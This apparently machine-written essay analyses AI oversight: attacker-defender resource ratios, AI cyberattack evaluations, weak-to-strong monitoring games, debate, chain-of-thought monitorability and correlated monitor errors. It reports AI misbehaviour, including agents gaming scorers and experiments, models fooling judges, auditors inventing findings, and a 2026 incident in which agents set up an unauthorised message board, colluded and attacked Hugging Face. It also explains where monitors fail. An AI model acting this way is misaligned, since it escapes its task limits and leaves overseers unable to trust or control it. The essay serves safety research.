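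Barak replied that the objection seemed to depend on defence needing infinitely more resources than attack, and saw no reason to believe this. But Barak did not promise safety, saying that defenders would need an advantage like the one the United States has over North Korea, not just the one it has over Russia.

The commenter said the ratio did not have to be infinite. If an asteroid had been heading for the earth in 1825, deflecting it would have taken finite resources, but nobody alive could have assembled them within a few years. A finite k doesn't protect defenders who can't reach it before the attack. This seems to me the strongest point in the exchange, and Barak's reply about infinity doesn't address it.

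The number of threats also matters because defenders have to divide their resources among them. Suppose attackers have 0.1 per cent of all compute and can put it all into any one of ten kinds of attack, each with a k of 20. Defending against one kind then takes 2 per cent of all compute. If defenders need a separate defence against each kind, they need 20 per cent, but if they can shift their whole effort to the attack that comes, 2 per cent is enough. Compute is easier to shift than most defensive resources. A data centre can switch from checking code to checking laboratory orders in minutes, whereas a vaccine factory cannot be used to shoot down missiles. Shifting compute helps only if the defenders recognise the attack in time.

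Greenblatt cited mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules of ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. He suggested that about 50 experts, with ten years and ample funding, could in principle create them and kill most of humanity. Another commenter thought this would be too hard and expected people to find countermeasures.

Barak, who said he was not an expert in biology, thought that 5,000 experts working on defence would have a good chance against 50 attackers, which amounts to guessing that k is at most 100 defenders per attacker. Greenblatt answered that even 5,000 might not keep deaths below 30 per cent, and that the true ratio could be "well over 100x". Antibiotics might protect people for a time, but most large plants could die, destroying agriculture.

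Greenblatt was more hopeful about the long run, and expected defence to have no great disadvantage once technology approached its limits. The worst ratios would come in "some intermediate period of technological development". Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar pattern, with the danger concentrated in the middle. But the eventual defences could be very unpleasant. Greenblatt mentioned one in which everybody would live inside the equivalent of a maximum-security biological laboratory.

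Greenblatt also said that American intelligence agencies might find it fairly easy to stop a mirror-bacteria project before it finished. So the same attack can have a k well over 100 after release and a far smaller one while the attackers are still hiring staff and ordering equipment. This is the best argument for monitors in the exchange. A monitor that reads an AI system's plans and actions works at the early stage, when k is smaller, and for some threats defence may be impossible later.

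Barak's argument also requires power to be spread among many systems. If there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, Barak writes, "we'd be doomed". Another commenter expected AI power to become highly concentrated, and expected the most powerful systems to be misaligned because companies that were careful about alignment would move more slowly. Barak answered that AI systems need to be aligned to be useful, so companies have a commercial reason to invest in alignment. The commenter replied that a system hiding its aims would look just as useful until it was too late. Customers can reward only the behaviour they see, so the market protects against such systems less well than Barak suggests.

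Attackers may also get more out of each chip because they ignore the law. A hostile system can run on stolen servers and pay its helpers from hacked accounts. A defender would usually be committing a crime if it broke into a private data centre to stop that system, so it might have to wait for the owner's consent or for a police force with jurisdiction. If such limits make the defenders' resources half as effective, the ratio they need doubles from k to 2k.

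The law gives defenders some advantages. They can raise money openly, obtain warrants and ask a cloud company to cut off a customer, while an attacker has to spend part of its resources on hiding. Governments could also loosen the rules for defensive AI, but that would allow powerful systems to break into other people's computers.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known version of the pessimistic view comes from a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. For instance, if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common household materials, cities might not have survived the discovery.

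According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited ability to prevent crimes, there is no effective global government, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will always want to cause destruction. In terms of the ratio, the hypothesis is that some future technology will have a k higher than any D/A such a world would maintain.

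Direct evidence that defenders can outweigh attackers is scarce. Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) opens with a passage about why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations. Possible explanations in the passage include that they all destroy themselves and that humanity is among the first, but the absence of signs alone doesn't show which is correct.

Barak rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis for two main reasons. If aligned systems dominate, they should discover any dangerous technology first and have time to prepare. He also argues that governments are more capable of prevention than Bostrom assumed in 2019, citing how quickly they ordered people to stay at home during the COVID-19 pandemic.

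The pandemic only partly supports this. As one commenter pointed out, countering COVID-19 cost far more than creating such a virus would have, and the restrictions used up political goodwill that governments may need next time. Greenblatt added that lockdowns would do little against mirror bacteria and might make matters worse.

The length of the defenders' head start can be estimated by comparing the best models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In 2025 evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks. Later tests, covering progress up to February 2026, found smaller gaps, but AISI warned that these gaps do not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps the best models made afterwards. A few months may be enough to fix software, but not to develop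 new crops.

Barak and Bostrom also worry about different amounts of harm. Barak's sigmoid curve describes how hard it would be to kill everyone, whereas Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation. An attack could therefore fall far short of extinction and still confirm Bostrom's hypothesis. Greenblatt similarly said that few people would take comfort in defeating a misaligned AI that had killed 90 per cent of humanity, and Barak agreed.

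Barak and Bostrom agree more about the remedy than Barak's rejection suggests. Bostrom's proposal for leaving the default condition includes much stronger preventive policing, and a dense network of AI monitors would provide some of that policing. Defensive co-scaling could work even in a vulnerable world, but only if society accepted far more monitoring than it has now.

### Evidence from cybersecurity in 2026

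AI systems already attack and defend computer networks, so cybersecurity offers better evidence about k than biology does. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* describes more capable models as helping both defenders and attackers. OpenAI published it after concluding that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra.

The ratio k can change even while defenders deal with a single software flaw. Suppose researchers use AI to find a serious flaw in a program that a million websites run, and its developers write a patch. As long as no attacker knows about the flaw, k may be low, because one good patch protects every site that installs it.

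Once news of the flaw gets out, k can rise sharply, because an attacker needs to find only one unrepaired server, while defenders have to update every server. Using more AI to find flaws doesn't protect a site whose owner is slow to install the repair.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In April, the most any model had managed was to break into a small, weakly defended network. AISI had not expected such fast progress (Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test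 in five hours*, 2026).

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute. The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them a head start, and no security team was watching the network.

The missing security team matters most for defensive co-scaling. Barak likes to quote a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who said that alarms, not locks, keep burglars out of a house. Zero Energy had good fixed defences but nobody to respond to an alarm. The test therefore shows that fixed defences can fail against a very cheap attack, but it provides little evidence about the k that active monitors would need. AISI could measure that k by putting AI monitors on the same network and raising their budget until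 the attacks failed.

Even then, the answer would apply only to the models tested. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, so the locks alone were enough against it, but they did not stop its successors, even though the network was the same. A safe ratio measured in compute or dollars can become obsolete with the next model release, because the new attacker can be more skilled on the same budget.

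## How well a weaker monitor can oversee a stronger system

When a developer has just trained its most capable model, it has no stronger model to use as a monitor. It could use a second copy of the new model, but the copy would probably share the original's flaws, and nobody has had time to learn how far to trust either. It could instead use an older model with a longer record of good behaviour, but older models are usually weaker. This creates a capability gap, the difference in ability between a monitored system and its monitor. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods by which weaker overseers, human or AI, supervise stronger AI systems.

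### Checking and doing

The main reason to think a weaker monitor can oversee a stronger system is that checking is often easier than doing. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 may mean trying more than twenty divisors, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The difference can be much larger for mathematical proofs. A proof may take years to find, but once its author has written out every step in a formal language, a simple program can confirm that each step follows from the ones before. The program doesn't need to understand the proof, and a cleverer author has no better chance of getting a false step past it. People only have to check that the theorem states what they meant.

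In his essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave as a central reason for optimism that judging work is easier than producing it. He notes that sports fans can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. He also cites an experiment by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, on how well its reviewing committees agree. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet the committees agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. For the papers rated highest, agreement on acceptance was 94 per cent.

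Long plans whose effects appear late are much harder to check. Suppose an AI system drafts a fifteen-year plan to rebuild a country's electricity grid. A weaker monitor can check the arithmetic, the sources and whether any step breaks the law, but not whether the lights will stay on in year twelve, which depends on prices, weather and politics. The country will have spent the money by the time anyone finds out. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), a talk, gives economic policy as an example of work that people may have no good system for judging.

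His essay names other exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is really yours. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to check than honest work. Leike also leaves open how much easier checking is without feedback from the real world. If a program might be dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. The lack of feedback matters a great deal for monitors, because to block an action before it does harm, they must judge it before anyone has seen its results.

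Leike proposes giving the checker an AI assistant. A person may struggle to find a bug in a large program, but if another model names the faulty line and an input that makes the program fail, the person can test that input. In Leike's series of levels, people can judge level-one tasks unaided, level-two tasks with help from an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, and so on. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) applies a similar idea to tests that have become too hard for evaluators to mark as a whole. The judge decides only whether a specific claim that evidence could refute is correct.

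However, confirming one flaw is easier than showing that no flaws remain. A reviewer who has confirmed and fixed nine bugs may still not know whether there is a tenth. A monitor that has to approve an action must determine whether any flaws remain. Leike also concedes that it may be hard to tell which level a task belongs to, and therefore when to trust the assistant.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* sets out AI safety researcher John Wentworth's disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano. Wentworth argues that people who don't know what to pay attention to will miss a product's flaws, and that this is normal for most goods. One example they argued over was the single-hose portable air conditioner. The buyer feels cold air coming out of the front but may not realise that the machine also blows air out of the room, which draws warm air in from elsewhere. Wentworth expects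 the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI.

Checking a system's work has to be easy enough for the particular monitor doing it, and it can be too hard for that monitor even when it is easier than the original work. A defender of Leike could reply that noticing the air conditioner's fault is still easier than designing a better one, which is probably true but doesn't help a buyer who fails to notice it.

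Leike accepts that AI systems could have an incentive to produce research that looks good but contains a fundamental flaw. He argues, though, that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, human researchers would be in trouble too, since nobody could convince anyone else of a correct solution. But the history of human research doesn't rule out the opposite problem, in which people are convinced too easily and adopt an unsound proposal because they can't see its flaw.

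### Oversight as a game

Arguments of this kind can't establish how large a gap is too large. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by treating oversight as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, the system trying to defeat oversight. They had up to 14 language models play both parts against one another in four games, then calculated ratings from the results.

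The ratings use the Elo system, which comes from chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an even chance of winning. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and p = 1/(1 + 10), so the Guard wins about one game in 11. With a gap of 200 points the Guard wins about 24 per cent of games, and with a gap of 800 points about 1 per cent.

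Each model has a general rating and a separate rating for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues took the general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. A 400-point gap in general ratings may be a different size in a particular game. If the game rating rises by only half a point for each general point, and equally capable players are evenly matched, the gap shrinks to 200 points and the Guard wins 24 per cent of the time instead of 9.

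They expected skill at any game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and finally level off once extra ability no longer helped. A simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly followed this pattern. The four oversight games were harder:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret enemy through discussion and votes.
- In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and picks the correct side. The judge is the Guard.
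- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a program so that it passes its usual tests but gives a wrong answer to one chosen input. The Guard inspects the code for hidden behaviour.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides the outcome.

The slopes of the fitted lines differed a lot between games. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis gained almost nothing. In Mafia, both sides improved as they became more capable, but the villagers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker much more than the inspector.

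From these lines, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed if the final Houdini were 400 general points above the first Guard. They let the Guard's side use a chain of intermediate models as overseers, and chose the number of links that worked best.

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
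| Wargames | 9.4% |

The success rate in Debate makes oversight look far more effective than it is, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. Success generally fell further as the capability gap between monitor and system widened.

All four figures are extrapolations, because the models' general ratings ranged only from 1,103 to 1,377 and no pair was 400 points apart. The estimate for Backdoor Code deserves particular caution. Even the strongest attackers won barely more than half their games against the weakest inspectors. Stronger attackers did better mainly because their altered programs worked more often. Among alterations that worked, those from strong models were no more likely to deceive the inspector than those from weak models. The share that work can't exceed 100 per cent, so attackers' performance should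 eventually level off unless stronger models also become better at concealment, but the estimates assume that it keeps rising.

The results may also understate the danger. The Houdinis were following instructions to misbehave in simplified games, and a system that had learned to deceive during training might be better at it. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the danger from any current system. The method is more useful, because a developer could repeat it with its own agents and monitors to find out which kinds of work favour the monitor. The developer could then require agents to work in those ways, for example by submitting small changes to a program along with evidence that each one is correct.

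### Chains of overseers

Leike's levels and the estimates in the table both depend on a chain of oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The capability gap at each step is smaller than if the first model oversaw the last one directly, but every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

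Take a total gap of 800 general points, in a game where skill rises point for point with general ability. Suppose also that the game favours the overseer, so that a Guard is 400 game points ahead of an equally capable Houdini. Their formula then gives:

| Links in the chain | Houdini's lead at each link | Chance each link holds | Chance all hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
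| 4 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | −300 | 85% | 27% |

A chain of four links raises the chance of success from 9 to 33 per cent, but eight links do worse than four because there are more places to fail. A chain also helps only if the game favours the overseer when both players are equally capable. If the game favours neither side and the total gap is 400 points, a single link succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Splitting the gap into two links of 200 points gives each link a 24 per cent chance of success, and the whole chain about 6 per cent.

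This calculation treats the links as independent, but a mistake at one link could carry over to the next, because an overseer that wrongly passed its own check might approve a successor with the same fault. Engels and colleagues note that such dependence could also reduce errors, and that they tested only single links.

Repeating the process adds to the risk. If each chain succeeds 95 per cent of the time and any failure is permanent, the chance of having avoided failure falls to half after 13 or 14 repetitions. The time this takes is called the control half-life, and it would be about seven years for a company that releases a new generation twice a year.

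### Learning from a weaker teacher

A weaker model can also help train a stronger one. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on weaker models' answers, including the mistakes. The strong models sometimes outperformed the weaker ones, a result known as weak-to-strong generalization. This suggests a way to narrow the capability gap between a monitor and the system it oversees, since developers could use a trusted older model to train a more capable monitor.

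The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5 if the weak teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 70 after learning from it, and the student's best possible score is 80.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) shows that later methods can improve substantially on early ones, but that the improvement can carry over poorly. Two researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising existing methods on a pair of small models, and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared results with one another, raising the score to 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

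Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks they had not worked on, but only 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method worked on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic notes that this was one early trial of one idea, but developers can't yet count on a weak teacher to produce a strong monitor, especially for work with no answer key.

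The agents also tried to game the experiment. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. They could do so partly because the task had a clear measure of success, which most alignment research lacks.

### Debate and assisted review

Leike's other proposal, an assistant that points out flaws, has had more testing. He reports that people who read a model's critiques found 50 per cent more flaws than people working alone, even though the model was no better than a human at the task. In his talk he recommends testing such help with a randomised trial. Researchers plant a flaw in some answers, show each reviewer either the original or the flawed version, and compare how many flaws reviewers find with and without assistance. This measures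 oversight of hard tasks without an expert who knows every correct answer.

Debate gives the judge two opposing sides. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), earlier experiments found that judges do better with a debate than with a single adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. But *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises earlier work in which weak models could judge strong ones in some conditions and failed when the capability gap became too large. Experiments from 2026 help clarify those conditions.

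In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposed a solution, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer could check. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no real difference in the other two. (The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.)

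Gemini 3 Flash, one of the successful judges, solved only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles itself, while its debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5 per cent. The judge's score still rose by 14 points. This is good evidence that a monitor can usefully check work far beyond its own ability, at least where it can test the critic's objection against the puzzle.

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the successful pairs from the unsuccessful ones. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to test the critic's claims itself. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts reviewed without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent of those with one. With a critic, it began to summarise the argument instead of examining the program. This explanation is tentative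 because it rests on only five pairs, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a monitor.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. On programming tasks, giving the judge a second adviser to defend its own solution was not a substitute for the critic. So a company with limited computing power might do better to run one independent critique of each important action than a long debate about a few of them.

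Debate can also keep a weak judge useful during training, when a stronger model has thousands of chances to learn what the judge rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a smaller, fixed model as its judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to persuade the judge without solving the problem. With a critic rewarded for arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

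Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without it. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate recovered about 45 per cent of the difference. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy with debate also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues found that an even weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the first model answer its critic made up for much of the loss.

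The critic also needed a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training would probably produce a critic that learns to exploit the judge.

People and AI judges may also respond differently to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran several experiments with 507 people in total. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft policy, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in short turns. Among people who judged alone,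 accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read the debate. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The debate group did improve, but 57.6 per cent is only modestly better than guessing between two answers. The group also started below chance, which left it more room to improve.

Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. When the researchers gave them no false beliefs to start with, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after it read the debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this could be chance. Accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, slightly worse than a coin flip.

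These findings conflict less with those of Elasky and colleagues than they might seem to, because some claims are easier to check than others. A judge can trace an objection to a program through the code, but a reader who knows nothing about supersonic aircraft has little way to check either side's claims. Much of what a monitor sees falls between these cases. It can easily confirm from the logs that an agent copied a password file, but may find it harder to confirm that the agent's ten-step plan serves some hidden purpose.

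### What the monitor can see

A weaker monitor can make up for some of its disadvantage with more computing power and better access to the stronger system's reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025, found that a weak monitor became better at catching a strong agent's misbehaviour when it had more computing power to reason with. Reading the agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, improved the monitor and increased the benefit of extra computing power. Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped.

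The same work found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that the longer reasoning makes the smaller model easier to monitor. This takes more computing in total, which the agent's owner could choose to pay for. Defensive co-scaling can therefore spend its budget on making the monitored system easier to watch as well as on making the monitor stronger.

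*Monitoring Monitorability* judged the leading models of the time generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, but that may not last. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Google reported in October 2026 that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

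Developers could respond by not training on the agent's written reasoning, but they would give up a method that can work well. *The Oversight Game* cites earlier work in which feedback on each step of a mathematical solution produced much better results than feedback on the final answer alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) acknowledges that training on the reasoning might be the right choice for safety even if it makes the reasoning less useful to monitors. A developer that trained on the reasoning could upgrade its monitor and still oversee its new agent less effectively than its old one, if the new agent's reasoning revealed less.

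## What adding more monitors achieves

A developer that cannot make its monitors more capable can still run more of them. If each monitor catches a given violation with probability p, and the monitors make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of n monitors catches it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of n monitors independently catches a violation with probability p, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.3, five monitors together miss 0.7^5 of violations, or about 17 per cent, and catch the other 83 per cent. Thirteen would catch 99 per cent. If this held in practice, a company could get excellent detection from mediocre monitors by paying for enough of them.

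But monitors may share a blind spot, a kind of violation that none of them recognises. If the blind spot covers 10 per cent of violations, no number of monitors can catch more than 90 per cent. A monitor that catches 30 per cent of all violations then catches a third of those outside the blind spot. If the monitors' misses there are independent, n monitors together catch 0.9 × (1 − (2/3)^n) of all violations.

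| Monitors | Caught if mistakes are independent | Caught with a 10% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 78% |
| 10 | 97% | 88% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 90% |

With five monitors, a blind spot changes the result by only five points, so a developer running a small trial could easily mistake its effect for bad luck. When there is a blind spot, going from ten monitors to twenty doubles the cost but improves the result by less than two points.

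This can happen even if monitors have some chance of catching every violation. Suppose each monitor has a 55 per cent chance of catching an easy violation and a 5 per cent chance of catching a hard one, and half of all violations are easy. The average is still 30 per cent, but five monitors now catch 60 per cent of violations instead of 83. Twenty catch only 82 per cent, because the first few catch nearly all the easy violations and leave mostly hard ones for the rest. These figures all assume that monitors miss violations only by mistake, and they would be even less accurate if a monitor deliberately kept quiet.

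### Evidence that models share mistakes

Correlated errors are mistakes that several monitors make on the same cases. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice exams. They checked how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for guessing.

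Some of this agreement probably arises because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. That could still limit the benefit of adding monitors, since a violation that looks innocent to one model may look innocent to the next for the same reason.

Using monitors from different developers helps, but not much. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement by only about 2 percentage points, after controlling for accuracy. On the second, a shared developer added about 7 points and a shared base architecture (the underlying design a model is built on) about 8. Choosing models that differed in both would therefore remove around a third of the agreement beyond chance.

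On the first leaderboard, accuracy mattered more than developer to how often two models made the same mistake. By the same regression, when two models of average accuracy from different companies both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure was about 74 per cent. For one pair from different companies with no publicly known connection, it was more than 99 per cent. A customer who bought both as monitors would have gained little from the second.

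A monitor usually gives a yes-or-no verdict, so what matters most is whether two monitors miss the same violations. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure that comes closer to this, called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models "agree" on a case here if both are right or both are wrong. If two monitors each catch 90 per cent of violations and their mistakes are independent, both will catch 81 per cent and both will miss 1 per cent, so they will agree on 82 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, k is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Adding the second monitor then cuts missed violations from 10 per cent to the 5.5 per cent that both miss, rather than to the 1 per cent given by the simple formula.

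In such a case, adding a weaker monitor could be better than adding a second strong one. A monitor that catches only 70 per cent of violations, but whose mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, would bring the pair to 97 per cent, compared with 94.5 per cent for two strong monitors.

Goel and colleagues refined the measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and account for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Preliminary results suggested that switching to a different architecture, such as Mamba, might not be enough to make models' mistakes more varied. The effect of different training data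 is harder to isolate because the leading developers seldom publish what they trained on.

AI judges are also more lenient towards models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key, and each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the same questions. This is probably because a judge that believes a wrong answer will accept it from another model.

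Both teams tested models on exam questions, and those models are now well behind the best. Neither team measured how much the misses of two current monitors overlap when they read a software agent's logs. A developer that tests its monitors on planted violations could also compare which violations each monitor misses, and choose the monitors whose misses overlap least.

### False alarms

More monitors can also mean more false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are violations. Even a monitor that catches 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the harmless actions would raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones each day, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. At five minutes an alarm, checking them would take about 840 hours a day, the full-time work of 105 people, and those people would soon come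 to expect each alarm to be false.

How the company combines several monitors makes a great difference. Here are five weak monitors that each catch 30 per cent of violations and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of harmless actions, again with independent mistakes:

| When the company acts | Violations caught, out of 100 | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| A single monitor flags the action | 30 | 10,000 |
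| Any of the five flags it | 83 | 50,000 |
| At least two of the five flag it | 47 | 100 |
| At least three of the five flag it | 16 | fewer than 1 |

The 83 per cent detection rate from the start of this section comes with five times as many false alarms as a single monitor raises. Requiring two of the five monitors to agree catches more than a single monitor does, with fewer false alarms. A majority vote catches only about half as much as one monitor. Correlated errors reduce the advantage of the two-monitor rule, because harmless actions that look suspicious tend to fool several monitors at once. For example, an agent with a good reason to copy a password file might set off all five.

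The other common arrangement is a second review, in which a slower and more thorough monitor examines only what the first one flagged. In the earlier example, the stronger monitor raised 90 true alarms and 10,000 false ones. If the second monitor confirms 90 per cent of the true alarms and dismisses 99 per cent of the false ones, 81 true and 100 false alarms reach the staff. Nearly half of these are real, and people can check them all in about 15 hours.

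The second monitor adds little computing cost, because it checks only about one action in a thousand. Even if each check cost a hundred times as much as one of the first monitor's, the monitoring bill would rise by only about 10 per cent. The larger drawback is that more violations get through. The first monitor misses ten and the second wrongly dismisses another nine, so the total nearly doubles, from 10 to 19. The second monitor may also flag many of the same harmless actions as the first. If it dismisses only 80 per cent of the false alarms, 2,000 are left. And if the company wants to block violations before they do harm, every flagged action has to wait for the second check.

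OpenAI has kept alerts few enough for people to read. IT Brief UK reports that a monitor of its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of an agent's work on a task) in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. Many of those came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. OpenAI also said the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so the comparison provides little evidence about violations that both they and the monitor would miss.

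Training a monitor to find problems can teach it to raise false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Under their early reward schemes, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They fixed this by comparing pairs of investigations and including targets without hidden bad behaviour. Haiku then matched the larger Opus 4.6 in their overall evaluation and rarely flagged an innocent target. A developer that can train small monitors to that standard can afford more of them, or use the savings for a careful second review.

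### Auditing the Hugging Face incident

The largest public test of AI systems as auditors came after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specific flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the reports that OpenAI and two outside research organisations released on August 26. About 1,200 agents found a message board that one of them had set up without permission, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. They worked together on ways to fool the software that scored their tasks. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.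 Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

The outside investigators were two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had debated the safe ratio with Barak. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). If each were two million tokens, one person would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them all.

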